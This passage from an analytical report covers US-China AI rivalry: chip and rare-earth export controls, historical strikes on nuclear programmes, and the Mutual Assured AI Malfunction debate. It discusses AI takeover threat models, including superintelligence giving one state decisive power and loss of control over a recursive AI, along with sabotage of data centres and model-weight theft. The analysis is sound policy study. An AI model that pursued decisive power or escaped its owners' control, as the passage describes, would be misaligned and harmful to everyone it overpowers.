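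| November 2026 | Restricts remote access to chips | Extends the suspension to 10 January 2027 and threatens countermeasures |

The autumn escalation began on 29 September 2025, when the Commerce Department extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed firms, which brought in thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China's commerce ministry added five more rare earths to its control list. It also announced that from December a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export a product from its own country if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of the product's value. Officials would decide case by case on licences for uses in advanced chips. The licence requirement closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule, and it could have let Beijing interfere with sales of chipmaking machines between the Netherlands and Taiwan.

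American and Chinese measures both hurt European companies that autumn. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, belonged to a Chinese company on the Entity List. The Dutch government took control of it on 30 September, citing a risk that production and know-how would leave Europe. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages most of its chips, and Honda had to cut production in North America. The Dutch suspended their order in November. The Netherlands had been one of Washington's main partners in restricting chipmaking tools, but its own industry was hurt by a dispute that an American rule had helped to bring on.

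Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff after the Chinese announcement. He and President Xi Jinping then met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed on a truce. For one year, China would suspend its October rules and the United States would suspend the subsidiaries rule. Washington also halved a 20 per cent tariff it had justified by citing the fentanyl trade, and both sides dropped new port fees. China promised easier licences for civilian buyers but kept the April system, so it could slow deliveries again without a new law.

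China extended the truce by two months on 9 November 2026, the day before it was due to expire. China will keep a 24 per cent tariff on American goods suspended and a 10 per cent tariff in force, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). The extension includes the pause on rare-earth restrictions, Fitzgerald reports in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November but reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

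### How far it changed American policy

The best evidence that rare earths changed American chip policy comes from American officials. In July 2025 Lutnick said the administration had included renewed H20 sales in the trade deal over magnets. The ban on design software also ended that month under the same deal. The subsidiaries rule lasted six weeks. Before 2025, Washington had described its chip controls as a national security matter not open to negotiation, and had not traded away any major part of them.

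The effect on Washington continued into 2026. That November, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) quotes him as saying he understood both sides of the argument, which was between the Treasury and the Commerce Department. The Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than the Commerce Department, wrote the November rule.

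The H200 decision is weaker evidence. Reuters ties it to the summit with Xi but also to months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Trump also wanted the tariff revenue. He disliked his predecessor's controls and listened to Nvidia, so he might have loosened them without pressure from China. The American position in the tariff dispute had also weakened, because courts had struck down the emergency tariffs Trump imposed in 2025.

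China's leverage also has limits. The United States never allowed sales to China of EUV machines or Blackwell chips, which matter most to a Chinese challenge in AI. It issued the rule on remote access a week after Beijing extended the truce, on the day Trump left to meet Xi. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry was more careful. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that it promised countermeasures only if Washington insisted on going its own way. China did not immediately cut off rare earths. Each government now knows that the other can hurt it, and both have so far used their chokepoints to bargain over limited parts of the other's policy.

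When a state uses a chokepoint, its target also starts looking for a way around it, as China's toolmakers did after 2018. In July 2025, to reduce American dependence on Chinese rare earths, the US Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it nearly twice the market price for its main product. Japan's experience suggests that replacing China will take a long time. In 2010, during a quarrel over disputed islands, China held back rare-earth shipments to Japan. Japan then paid for mining and refining elsewhere, including an Australian company's plant in Malaysia, but fifteen years later it still bought about 60 per cent of its rare earths from China, down from about 90.

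## Sabotage and preventive strikes, and whether AI projects would face them

Export controls slow a rival without attacking it, but a government that expects the rival to become unstoppable may decide they are not enough. The political scientist Robert Powell concluded in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a declining state prefers war now if the coming shift in power is larger than what the war would destroy.

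In an invented example, two states are quarrelling over something worth 100. War would destroy 20 of it and leave 80 for the winner. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning today, so war is worth 48 to it and 32 to its rising rival. In five years the rival will have an 80 per cent chance of winning. It will then accept no settlement below the 64 it could get by fighting, which leaves the declining state with 36 at most. The declining state does better to fight now for 48, because the rival's expected gain from war will rise by 32 while war destroys only 20. Both would prefer to split the 100 equally and avoid war, but the rising state cannot commit itself to accepting 50 once it can get 64. If the rival's chance of winning rose only to 55 per cent, its expected gain would rise by 12 and the declining state would wait.

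An AI hegemon might be able to take everything without a fight. The declining state in the example would then end up with nothing if it waited, while even a war that destroyed 60 of the 100 would be worth 24 to it. Doubt about whether the hegemon could do this makes war less attractive. If the state sees only a one in ten chance of losing everything and otherwise expects to keep 60, waiting is worth 54, more than the 48 it could expect from the less destructive war. It would fight only if it put the chance above one in five, so its decision depends heavily on how sure its leaders are of the danger.

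If the victim does not retaliate, an attacker loses far less in a raid on one plant than in a war, so a smaller shift in power can justify the raid. The raid also achieves less if the victim can rebuild.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

In the Second World War, German physicists planned a reactor that needed heavy water, a rare form of water that came almost entirely from a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. Norwegian commandos sent from Britain blew up the production equipment in February 1943. The Germans had it running again within months, so American bombers attacked the plant in November, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry that was taking the remaining stock towards Germany. The Germans never got a reactor working, partly because they were short of heavy water. But German officials had concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war, and they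 never built an industry to make one. The Allies attacked because they could not tell how little progress Germany had made towards a bomb. They were already at war with Germany, so the raids did not risk starting one.

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme shortly before the first Chinese test. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also discussed air strikes and raids by agents from Taiwan. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) describes a State Department study which argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked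 attack, and China tested its bomb on 16 October.

In Powell's terms, the Americans expected a small shift in power. An American attack would also have relied on poor information, because analysts expected a plutonium bomb and China used enriched uranium. In 1969, after fighting on the Chinese border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow attacked Chinese nuclear sites. Washington discouraged the idea, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

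In June 1981 Israel destroyed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor in an air raid, before it had started running. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), found that Iraq had no well-organised weapons programme before the raid, and that the reactor was badly suited to making bomb material while French technicians and international inspectors were watching. After the raid Saddam Hussein backed a secret uranium enrichment effort that grew to employ thousands of people. Inspectors discovered its full size only after Iraq's defeat in 1991. Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq had to start again and still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Both sides can be right, because the raid closed off a possible route to a bomb but also made Saddam more determined and his programme much harder to detect.

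In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in its eastern desert with North Korean help, and Syria did not start again. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the strike for over ten years, which made it easier for President Assad to deny that the reactor had existed and to leave the attack unanswered. Syria had few nuclear experts of its own, and after 2011 it was in a civil war.

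Iran had nuclear experts, and attacks never stopped its programme for long. Stuxnet, a computer worm that investigators attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged enrichment centrifuges at Natanz around 2009 and 2010. It probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt the most dangerous AI work. Iran replaced the machines, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Two days after sabotage cut the power at Natanz in April 2021, Iran announced that it would for the first time enrich uranium to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

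By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of this uranium, enough for some ten bombs if enriched further. Israel attacked on 13 June, bombing plants and killing scientists and commanders, and American bombers struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Iran stopped cooperating with inspectors, who lost track of the uranium. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, in a much wider war that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other top officials, according to AFP's *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026).

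In peacetime, attacks on nuclear programmes nearly always came from the stronger side, against targets that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Israel has the only nuclear arsenal in the Middle East, and its attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran protected that monopoly. The United States had a similar advantage over the Soviet Union after 1945 and China in 1964, and both times it debated preventive action and held back. The Soviet Union responded to the American monopoly by spying on the bomb project and copying its design. The clearest exception came during a war, when Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona plant in February 1991 and missed.

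China and the United States each train their own AI researchers and could rebuild after an attack. In that respect they are more like Iran than Syria, though unlike Iran, both have nuclear weapons.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by the Americans Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicted that great powers would sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear standoff known as Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD).

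Their reasoning resembles Powell's. They think that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, could overpower everyone else. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that American assurances of peaceful intent would not reassure Russia. A state could gain the lead quickly through what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people. The owner might also lose control of the recursion, which would give even allies a reason to stop it.

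According to Hendrycks and Khoja, rivals could stop a frontier AI project today. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that their owners cannot easily put them underground. Most AI companies guard their secrets poorly, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

The three authors expect states to escalate in steps, from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The other side could back down at each step. The authors want governments to discuss in advance which projects they would not tolerate. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and not protecting them so heavily that rivals could no longer threaten them. Inspections would gradually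 replace spying.

*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version for the American public published in TIME, urges the United States to make clear that a rival's destabilising project will provoke retaliation, while tightening chip controls and keeping its competitive edge. A reader in Beijing could fairly conclude that the arrangement would not be mutual, because Washington wants to be able to stop China's projects while China remains too weak to stop America's.

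Nuclear deterrence threatens a state with retaliation after it attacks, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) threatens a state with attack before its AI project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Both aim to stop a project before it succeeds, but Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, as a nuclear-armed AI rival could.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find that none of them is certain to hold for AI. Hendrycks and Khoja responded to most of these points in September 2025.

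| What nuclear deterrence has | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | Hendrycks and Khoja in reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A clear line, the launch of a missile | Progress is gradual, so no single step obviously justifies an attack | Fully automated AI research is a usable line, and vaguer threats can also deter |
| Warning of an attack | Developers can hide projects, and outsiders can misjudge what a model can do | States already spy, and can press each other for inspections |
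| A known attacker | AI could help an attacker to pose as someone else | The prospect of sabotage deters, whoever carries it out |
| Forces that survive a first strike | Nobody knows whether defences against advanced AI would hold | MAIM does not depend on retaliation |
| Near-certain success | Cyberattacks can fail, and owners can rebuild data centres | Current projects are very exposed, and protecting them would slow them down |
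| Weapons that stay inert | Owners could lose control of an AI system | This gives other states another reason to intervene |
| Shared understanding | Few governments think in these terms | Security officials know the stakes, and norms will adapt |

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that nobody should judge a policy of prevention by whether it allows retaliation. But a threat to sabotage a project deters its owner only if the owner expects the sabotage to work and expects to be better off by stopping. Researchers at RAND argued that a state that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to escape sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even then, because the racing state must spend money on protection, may avoid the riskiest methods, and reveals its intentions if it refuses to talk. This is a weaker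 claim than MAIM's name implies. They describe a way to slow a determined rival and learn about it, which may or may not deter it.

### Whether a state could see the danger in time

To sabotage the right project at the right moment, a state has to know how close its rival is to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that spies could tell. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to count, but a better algorithm can matter as much and is harder to observe. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though the United States had watched Chinese AI for years. Spies would also have to follow many laboratories at once, and a state that fears sabotage will lie about its progress.

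Arnold distinguishes two mistakes a state could make. It might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, take this for a bid for dominance, and attack without cause. Or it might miss a rival's breakthrough and learn of it only once the rival is dominant. If leaders believe that missing a breakthrough would be fatal, they will lean towards attacking on weak evidence. Each side knows this about the other, so each has a reason to strike first.

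Hendrycks and Khoja reply that bad intelligence would endanger any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it does more damage once governments have prepared attacks and announced that they will use them. When the Allies raided Norway to stop a German bomb, and when the Americans forecast a Soviet bomb for 1953, their estimates were wrong by years, even though those programmes needed mines, factories and special materials, which are easier to detect than research on a company's servers.

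Inspections could reduce the uncertainty, and MAIM's proponents think the threat of attack would push rivals to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs a believable threat to obtain inspections but needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI thinks states could avoid this problem only by threatening targets unrelated to dangerous AI, and it calls such blackmail unprecedented.

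Choosing a threshold for an attack is just as difficult. MIRI objects that AI does a growing share of research at every company, so a developer can approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. A model trained for ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research. Users can make a finished model much more capable by giving it new tools, so a test at the end of training may not show whether it will cross the threshold. And if the threshold is full automation, an attacker would have very little time left. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion would need months or years to produce superintelligence, which they regard as plenty of time. They would also accept earlier thresholds.

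They defend vagueness with the example of the American power grid. The United States has hinted that it might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly where the line lies, and nobody has taken down the grid. But everyone would notice if the grid failed, so both the attacker and the victim would know that the line had been crossed. Automated research happens inside a company, and even the company's own staff might disagree about whether it had begun. Vagueness is a much bigger problem when the parties cannot agree afterwards on whether anyone crossed the line.

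MIRI would move the line much earlier, to the factories that make advanced chips or to the concentration of large numbers of chips in data centres. This rule would be easier to enforce because inspectors and satellites can watch these sites. It would be harder to accept because states would be deterring each other from advanced AI as a whole, and would have to give up many of its benefits for a time.

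### What sabotage would achieve, and what it would provoke

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The MAIM proposal covers a smaller set of targets, since only a few sites hold enough chips to train a frontier model. But different companies own those sites, and a company that lost one could move its work to others. Cyberattacks have a similar limit, since developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to the last good one.

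In tabletop exercises watched by MIRI's staff, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. This slowed progress on both sides but did not stop it. Even physical strikes did not stop it in the games MIRI's analyst had seen. The analyst admits to having seen only a few games, and players' choices also depend on what the organisers tell them about AI.

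Delaying a rival could be more useful in AI than it was in the nuclear cases. Chinese models are about seven months behind, so sabotage that set the leader back half a year could let China nearly catch up before anyone had a decisive advantage. MIRI treats mere delay as a weakness of MAIM, but it may be all that a close second needs. A state far behind would gain much less from it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

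Theft could also close the gap without damaging anything. A defender of MAIM, replying under Wildeford and Delaney's article, counts stealing a model's weights as a kind of maiming because it narrows the gap between states. Theft is also the closest parallel to Soviet espionage at Los Alamos. As long as AI companies remain poorly protected against theft, a rival has an easier option than sabotage and much less reason to risk a war.

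Better security would remove this option. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if projects also became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and MAIM would become dangerously unstable. Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that MAIM would need companies to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet open enough for foreign governments to watch and disrupt them. Companies don't deliberately aim for that level of security, and one that suffered a theft or an attack would try to raise it.

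The victim might also hit back. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader would have to weigh the chance of American domination against the chance of nuclear war, and might prefer to risk domination. Covert sabotage is less likely to provoke retaliation because the victim may be unable to prove who did it, but this also makes it hard to deter. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller writes that a leading state could make attacks on its projects unlikely to succeed, threaten to punish them, or make rivals less eager to attack by offering openness or shared technology. Doubt about the attacker's identity most weakens the threat of punishment.

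Mazarr also objects that MAIM gives a state a reason to hurry. A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could prevent the attack, so a leader who expected sabotage might race harder and in greater secrecy. Mazarr expects each side to study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

These disagreements lead to opposite advice about data centres. The MAIM proposal would keep them vulnerable, because a rival that can reach them has less to fear. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and defending them, and publicly promising not to attack anyone else's. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience first and would not try to win the race or slow it down. Wildeford and Delaney mention a harsher version in which the United States protects its projects, conceals their progress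 and threatens massive retaliation. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed thresholds.

The case for resilience is stronger if AI brings gradual advantages, because a well-protected leader would then cause little alarm. If one state were about to gain a decisive advantage, protecting its data centres would look to rivals like preparation to use that advantage. Mazarr accepts that a single dramatic threshold could change his conclusion, but thinks superintelligence will arrive unevenly, in many steps and over years.

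### The data centres in the Gulf

In early March 2026, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* describes the drones as part of a barrage against the Gulf states in response to the American and Israeli attack. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, judged this to be the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

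Iran seems to have struck Amazon deliberately. AFP's early report described collateral damage across the Gulf cities, but Tom's Hardware reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* reports a later strike in Bahrain and an Iranian list of 18 technology companies, including Nvidia, Oracle and the Emirati AI company G42.

The drones put two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati service out of action. Amazon divides the service this way so that customers can switch zones when one fails. After the later attacks, Amazon said the region could not reliably support its customers' applications. This supports the MAIM paper's claim that large data centres are easy to damage, and the attackers used drones rather than a great power's bombers.

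Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain are weak evidence that states would attack an AI project. The services that failed were ordinary cloud computing, storage and databases that local businesses relied on. Iran was already at war and wanted to make the war costly for the United States and its partners, and nothing suggests that it was trying to stop anyone from developing advanced AI. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports analysts' view that the attacks signal a new kind of war. The attacks do show that a weaker state will strike the stronger side's computing power when it is within range and fighting has already begun.

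The risk of attack matters for where companies build AI data centres. In 2025 OpenAI and G42 announced a very large one in Abu Dhabi, within easy reach of Iranian drones. An attacker might hope for a milder American response to a strike on the Emirates than to one on American soil.

### How likely is a preventive attack over AI?

In RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) assume that AGI is on the way and ask what governments would do. They consider how large a shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. After working through three scenarios, they judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and lower than the argument over MAIM would suggest. They also find that a state would be more likely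 to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

That agrees with the nuclear cases, in which the stronger side attacked. It also makes sense in Powell's terms, because a state that already has powerful AI may expect to win quickly and lose little. A state trying to prevent a monopoly, by contrast, has to act on uncertain evidence and use its existing weapons against a rival that is about to become stronger.

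*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* puts the odds of attack highest if leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages and lasting benefits for whoever develops it first, according to the final version as quoted in the newsletter Import AI. Import AI concludes that officials need to be told how powerful AI might become so they can prepare, but that telling them could also make them more willing to attack.

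*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a simple game. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so both sabotage. The game becomes less stable if it includes decisive weapons or the possibility of striking first, but cooperation becomes possible again if it includes dangers that threaten both players, such as AI that nobody controls.

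Neither Beijing nor Washington is known to have sabotaged the other's AI projects. There may have been secret attempts, and American chip controls have a similar purpose, but Root's one-round game predicts something more drastic. The only danger its players face is each other's sabotage, whereas the two governments also risk nuclear war and the loss of a great deal of trade. They also have officials who doubt that the prize is as large as the game assumes.

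Chinese doubts may be the most important of these restraints at present. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly do not see a moment of decisive disadvantage approaching. They see the competition as gradual and think putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, China might recognise the danger too late to respond. A sudden American breakthrough, or simply American officials insisting that one was near, could change their minds.

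Jacob Stokes of CNAS, a Washington think tank, made the most explicit proposal for a strike in August 2026. He wrote that if China made a surprise breakthrough and came close to AGI first, the American government should consider military strikes on the data centres used to train and run the system, even before it was finished. Officials would have to choose the targets and weapons and weigh the risk of escalation. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, says the idea has been widely criticised as reckless but leaves out the condition about a surprise breakthrough. Chinese officials who read only that entry would conclude that an influential American institute wants to bomb their data centres. Reading the full proposal would not reassure them much, because Stokes still wants Washington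 to consider attacking a nuclear power to stop it from winning a race that American companies are openly trying to win.

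## American claims to AI dominance and China's response

The American government is also openly trying to win the AI race. On 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office, President Trump signed an order that made it national policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance". In July the White House published *Winning the Race*, usually called the AI Action Plan, which opens by describing "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It lists more than 90 measures, including faster permits for data centres, sales of complete packages of American chips, models and software to friendly countries, and resistance to Chinese influence in the bodies that set international AI rules. In November Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a programme to train AI on the government's scientific data, and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project.

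The White House wrote mostly about market share, technical standards and data centres. The bolder claim, that AI could let one side permanently overpower the other, came in 2024 from two people in the AI industry. In his June essays, Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would bring a "decisive economic and military advantage". He expected the American government to take over the most advanced work by 2027 or 2028. He also wanted a lead of perhaps two years rather than two months, to leave time to make the technology safe.

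In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies gain a "clear advantage" in powerful AI by building quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking tools from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and would share the benefits with countries that backed it. Its opponents would become isolated and eventually find it better to "give up competing with democracies". Amodei compared the offer of benefits to Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. But Eisenhower made his offer after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, and he did not ask Moscow to stop competing.

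Trump has said that the main thing in the AI race is beating China (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In 2026 his administration began to call all AI "super intelligence", or SI, so a Chinese official who hears that the United States leads the world in super intelligence has to work out whether the speaker means existing AI such as chatbots or a system that could disarm China.

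### AlphaGo and the plan of 2017

Chinese strategists have misread an American AI project before. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game that experts had expected computers to need another decade to master. Elsa Kania, who studied the Chinese military at CNAS, described in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) how the match led Chinese officers to hold high-level seminars on AI in war. They thought a machine that could plan in Go might also help a commander. Some military writers treated AlphaGo as part of the Pentagon's strategy for keeping its technological edge, although DeepMind was a private laboratory.

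That belief was wrong about DeepMind, but a Chinese analyst would have better grounds for it today. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to run the leading project. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that Washington was consulting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about their most powerful models, and he called the companies "very good partners" (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

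In July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie, China's cabinet, the State Council, published a national AI plan. The plan called for China to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set targets for the size of the core AI industry: 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and one trillion in 2030. Two professors who had advised the government told the New York Times that AlphaGo's earlier victory over Lee Sedol had been a "Sputnik moment" for officials.

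AI was already a government priority, though. On 16 March 2016, the day after the match with Lee ended, China's legislature approved a five-year plan that named AI as a field for breakthroughs. Officials had drafted the text long before the match. AlphaGo can therefore explain the scale and urgency of the 2017 plan, but not China's decision to pursue AI.

### What China has offered instead

Beijing's recent plans focus more on putting AI to use than on building the most capable model. In August 2025 the State Council's AI Plus policy set targets for adoption of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. In October the Communist Party's leadership set the direction for the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2026. The leadership called for AI throughout the economy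 and for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and basic software, which suggests that it worries about being cut off from foreign technology.

Chinese spending commitments are large but smaller than American ones. In January 2025 the state set up an AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion, and the state-owned Bank of China promised one trillion yuan, about $140 billion, over five years for AI companies and their suppliers. In February the technology company Alibaba announced 380 billion yuan of spending on computing over three years. On 21 January, OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. Stargate probably affected when Beijing publicised its money more than how much it spent. The state had registered its fund four days before the Stargate announcement, and although the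 Bank of China made its promise two days after it, a five-year programme takes longer than that to design.

China has won more users abroad with cheap models than with speeches. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of output, while OpenAI charged $60, and it let anyone download and run the model for free. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme built a new model for south-east Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese models have also gained ground on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. American models had 76 per cent of its traffic in September 2025, but a year later Chinese models handled about three times as much as American ones, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. OpenRouter attracts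 people looking for low prices, and its figures leave out the many customers who buy directly from American companies.

Open weights also protect foreign users in a way that GPS never did. Once a company in Jakarta has downloaded a model, neither Beijing nor the developer can switch it off. China can still withhold the next version, and the user still needs chips to run the current one, but this comes close to a foreclosure guarantee. Chinese companies provided it without a treaty, largely because giving models away was a quick way to win users from better-known American rivals.

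China's diplomats have courted the same countries. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, in which China declared that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI and objected to exclusive groups. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI skills, with more than 140 co-sponsors. On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The contrast with the American plan helped China, but Li was speaking at an annual conference whose date had been set long before, and his proposal followed from the 2023 initiative.

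A year later, at the same Shanghai conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). In November 2026 Xi promised $20 million for cooperation among Asia-Pacific economies in areas including digital technology, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). That is far less than the cost of a single large data centre.

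Beijing prefers the United Nations as the main forum for AI rules, and it has good reason to. Unlike the Soviet Union in 1946, China expects to win votes in the General Assembly, where most members are developing countries that own no frontier models. The United States would give up much more than China by accepting majority rule.

### Is China racing because of what Americans say?

In August 2026, CNAS examined four readings of how far China is pursuing AGI and concluded that the truth is a messy, still-changing mixture of all four. AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the "North Star" for Chinese AI developers that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never become one. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) argues that limits on the industry and the government's own priorities have pushed Chinese developers to compete in other ways. The AI Plus targets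 and the low prices fit that description.

Some Americans suspect that Beijing talks about safety and shared rules to slow the United States down while Chinese companies catch up. Any rule that delays the most advanced models would set the United States back more than China. A White House memo by Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). If the accusation is right, China would gain from any pause in American development during which the copying continued.

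China's conduct in the talks does not fit this theory well, because a state that wanted to slow its rival would arrive with a list of limits. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, complains that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue, leaving the Americans to propose many of the topics. Foreign minister Wang Yi asked in October 2026 for "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), but he did not ask for a pause. Chinese officials want rules that protect their access to AI and bind the United States, as most states behind in a technology would.

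Beijing seems to react more to what American AI can do than to what Americans say about it. AlphaGo came before the 2017 plan, and in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo, the Party's top policy body, called for attention to general AI for the first time. Neither AlphaGo nor ChatGPT came with a declaration of dominance. Stalin, too, responded to a demonstration, the bombing of Hiroshima. Chinese companies that aim for AGI also chose that goal before the strongest American statements. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 to pursue AGI, and said the next year that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

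American declarations may still matter because they give Chinese officials who want more self-reliance something to quote against colleagues who would rather buy Nvidia's chips, as Lutnick's remark about addiction did. Years of speeches about dominance could also make Chinese leaders more likely to assume that a powerful new American model has a hostile purpose. Both effects are hard to measure because export controls, which began before the speeches grew so blunt, have similar effects and do China more direct harm.

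Some of the advice to Washington would also worry a Chinese reader. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China builds it first, and run an exercise on when to intervene to stop China from building it. It recommends diplomatic channels with China as well.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

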